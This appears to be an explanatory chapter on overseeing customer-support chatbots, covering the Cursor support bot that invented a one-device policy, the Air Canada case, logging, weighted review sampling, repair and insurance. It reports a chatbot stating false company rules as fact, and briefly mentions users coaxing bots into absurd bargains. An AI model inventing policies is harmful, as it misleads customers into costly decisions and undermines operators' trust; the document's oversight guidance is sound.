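In April 2025 a support bot's false answer became public within hours because customers hated it. The bot answered support emails for Cursor, an AI-powered code editor made by the start-up Anysphere. Switching between machines was logging some users out. When one of them wrote to support, the bot replied under the name "Sam" that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

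Sam was an AI bot, and Cursor had no such rule. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) reports that the user posted the reply on Reddit, where other customers said they were cancelling. One said he ran ten machines at once and didn't want ten subscriptions. The company answered about three hours later, when the story was already spreading fast. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes a wave of cancellations, but Cursor didn't respond to the magazine's questions and the number is unknown.

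Cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and wrote, "We have no such policy." Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes a report in The Register, includes his explanation that AI wrote the first replies to support emails and that the company now clearly labelled them. Cursor also refunded the developer who raised the issue. A race condition (a bug that depends on which of two processes finishes first) had caused the logouts by creating unwanted sessions on slow connections, and the company fixed it.

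The invented rule did damage beyond the cancellations, because users who believed the logouts were intended had no reason to report them as a bug. The new label would not have kept the false rule out of the email.

Cursor was also lucky in how it found out, because the rule was unwelcome and Cursor's customers were programmers who discuss problems in public. A customer who is falsely promised a generous refund has no reason to complain until the claim fails.

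### What to record

The operator needs its own record of what the assistant told people. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, gave similar advice in its 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025 according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Its chapter *GenAI* warns about hallucinations and says that "incorrect interpretation of rules, regulations or policies" can affect decisions. It suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check outputs for errors.

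These suggestions create no new duties. But FINRA reminds firms that its existing rules, including those on supervision, recordkeeping and communications, apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A broker whose assistant misstates a withdrawal rule therefore can't argue that the regulations apply only to humans.

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) as guidance for businesses whose AI agents answer queries or process refunds. As the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises it, businesses should regularly check that the agents deliver correct results and should fix problems quickly, especially if an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

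An operator should add three things to FINRA's list: a link from each transcript to the version of the policy in force that day, the passages that the search returned, and any tool calls. Without the link, a reviewer in September can't tell whether a reply from June was wrong when it was given or has since gone out of date. The operator has to keep these records long enough to cover late disputes, within the limits of privacy law. Air Canada, for example, received Moffatt's screenshot about three months after the chat.

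### Which conversations to review

Reading a random sample sounds fair and thorough, but it misses rare errors. If one answer in 500 is wrong and a reviewer reads 200, the chance that she finds no error at all is

(499/500)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

So two times in three she would report no wrong answers in her sample, even though 100 customers would have received one among the month's 50,000 conversations. She would need to read about 1,500 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

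She can do much better by choosing a type of question first and then sampling at random within it. The airline in the earlier calculation gets 20,000 questions a month about baggage and 400 about bereavement refunds, eight of which the assistant answers wrongly. The bereavement errors cost customers far more, but a random sample of all questions would include hardly any of them.

| How she uses 200 reviews | Bereavement answers read | Chance of finding at least one of the eight errors |
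|---|---|---|
| At random from all 20,400 | About 4 | 8% |
| 100 from each type | 100 | 90% |
| All on bereavement refunds | 200 | Over 99% |

But the sample no longer matches the mix of questions that the airline's customers ask. If she reads 100 answers of each type and finds two errors about bereavement and one about baggage, the sample's error rate is 1.5%. Weighting each type by its real share of the questions gives an error rate of about 1%. She should also set aside some reviews for conversations that fit no type, since the list of questions will have gaps and the software will put some messages in the wrong group.

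A language-model judge can read every conversation, provided that people also check some of those it passes. Both the model and the people have to compare the reply with the relevant rule, because a polite wrong answer followed by "thanks, that's great" looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the airline offers only a voucher.

### Disputes and later decisions

Some errors can be found when an employee decides a matter that the assistant has already advised on. If an employee rejects a refund claim, for example, the software can check whether the claimant used the assistant first and show the employee what the assistant said. If the assistant's answer conflicts with the employee's decision, the person responsible for the rule should decide which is right, since employees also make mistakes.

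This check costs little and could find expensive errors early. At Air Canada, it might have exposed the chatbot's mistake as soon as staff refused Moffatt's claim, even if he had not provided the screenshot.

When a chatbot wrongly tells customers they can't have something, the error won't show up in applications, because customers who believe the answer don't apply. Reviewers should therefore read more of the replies in which the chatbot tells customers no.

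When a customer says "but your chatbot told me," the employee should log a possible error, even if the customer turns out to have misread the reply. Just paying the customer and closing the complaint may satisfy her, but the assistant will go on giving the same answer to the next customer.

### The order of repair

The operator should be able to replace free-form answers on one type of question with a fixed text or a handoff within minutes, without waiting for a developer. The Hamm clinic switched off its whole chatbot, which was safe but also stopped the correct answers. The narrower switch is worth building before launch, because nobody will want to design it while customers are complaining publicly.

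Repairing a wrong answer includes finding everyone who received it. A model rarely words a false rule the same way twice, so searching for one sentence will miss most cases. If the answer came from an outdated page, the log of retrieved passages shows which conversations used that page. If the model made the answer up, someone has to check every conversation on that subject, going back at least to the last change to the model or its instructions.

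The operator should first notify people who can still avoid a loss. If the airline catches the false refund reply within a day, the woman can still cancel before departure and get her voucher. A public correction such as Truell's helps, but a Cursor customer who accepted the rule without complaint and bought a second subscription might never have seen it. If the chat was anonymous, a notice on the website and in the chat window may be the operator's best option.

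**Decide whether to honour it.** This needs to happen quickly, because the people whom the operator contacts will ask.

Repairing a wrong answer includes correcting its source. Air Canada told Moffatt it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. What needs updating depends on the cause. A chatbot may invent a rule because of a gap in the company's documents, since companies write down the limits they impose but rarely mention that a limit doesn't exist. Adding a sentence such as "You can use your subscription on several machines" would give a bot like Sam the correct policy to find.

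The operator should add the case to the tests and then run the full set again, since a new instruction can make previously correct answers wrong.

### When to honour a wrong answer

The airline could honour its assistant's answer by giving the woman the full refund the assistant described. At the least, it should undo the harm by giving her the C$400 voucher she would have got if the assistant had answered correctly.

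Honouring a wrong answer is the better choice when the assistant made a clear statement about the operator's own rules and the customer reasonably acted on it before anyone corrected it. This often costs less than disputing the claim. Air Canada's refusal added C$161 in interest and fees to damages of about C$651, not counting staff time and publicity. BMW Toronto reinstated its chatbot's price after a call from journalists, although it may have had no legal duty to. The case for honouring the answer is weaker if the customer hasn't yet acted, since a prompt correction leaves her no worse off. If the assistant wrongly told a customer she wasn't entitled to a refund, the operator still owes her the refund.

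The cost of honouring false answers depends on how many affected customers the operator is willing to look for. Honouring all eight false bereavement answers in a month would cost the airline C$5,200. Paying only the customers who complain would be much cheaper, but the others would bear their own losses, so the operator should search for recipients before deciding whom to pay. If an outdated page gave everyone the same false answer for ten days, about 130 people would have seen it, and honouring it could cost up to C$85,000. An operator that can't afford that should at least compensate each customer for what they lost by believing the answer.

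Managers worry that a generous policy invites abuse. People have tried to get chatbots to promise absurd bargains, as with the one-dollar Tahoe, and screenshots are easy to fake. Complete transcripts address much of this problem because the operator can check a screenshot against its own copy and see whether the customer asked a plain question or spent an hour pushing for a discount.

Logs also reveal most attempts to get an exploitable false answer by asking the same question repeatedly. If the assistant gets a question wrong 2% of the time, someone who asks it 50 times has roughly a 64% chance of getting at least one false answer. But the log would also show dozens of correct answers, so that person could hardly claim to have believed the false one. Someone who used a new anonymous chat each time would be harder to catch. Capping what staff may pay without approval limits the damage, as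 does stopping the false answer quickly, because a known error is the easiest to exploit.

Only the passenger who asked the chatbot was misled, which is a reason to pay them and not a passenger who phoned and heard the correct rule, even though the difference in treatment is somewhat unfair.

### Insurance for chatbot errors

Older liability policies may cover AI errors simply because they don't mention them, but insurers are now adding exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, introduced exclusions for generative AI. The law firm Fenwick compares the change with how insurers earlier dealt with cyberattacks. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three ISO exclusions and a broader one from the insurer Berkley.

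| Exclusion | Type of policy | Claims it removes, if they arise from AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary | Use or development of AI, including any content or messages it generates |

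The ISO exclusions matter to a pharmacy whose assistant gives dangerous advice, or to a company whose assistant defames someone, since "personal and advertising injury" normally includes defamation. They make little difference to a company whose assistant states a false refund rule, because the loss is purely financial and a general liability policy would probably not have covered it anyway. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers clients' losses from a firm's mistakes, is more likely to cover that loss, but Berkley's exclusion would remove this cover.

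It is unclear how many policies contain these terms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO wording. She expected rapid adoption but said some insurers might charge a higher premium instead. No leading court case has yet settled how to read the exclusions.

An operator can also buy insurance specifically for AI. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times report on the website of the start-up Armilla, describes policies underwritten at Lloyd's of London that pay damages and legal fees when a customer or another third party sues. By contrast, a broker quoted in the report said that a general technology policy covering $5 million might limit AI-related claims to $25,000.

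Under the Armilla policy, the insurer first assesses how well a chatbot works and pays only if it later performs worse than expected, for example if its rate of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected. If a chatbot had always been wrong 5% of the time, the operator would still be responsible for the customers harmed by those errors.

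The operator would need regular, properly weighted reviews to show such a decline. It should also check with the insurer before voluntarily honouring a false answer, because the cover is reportedly for claims in court.
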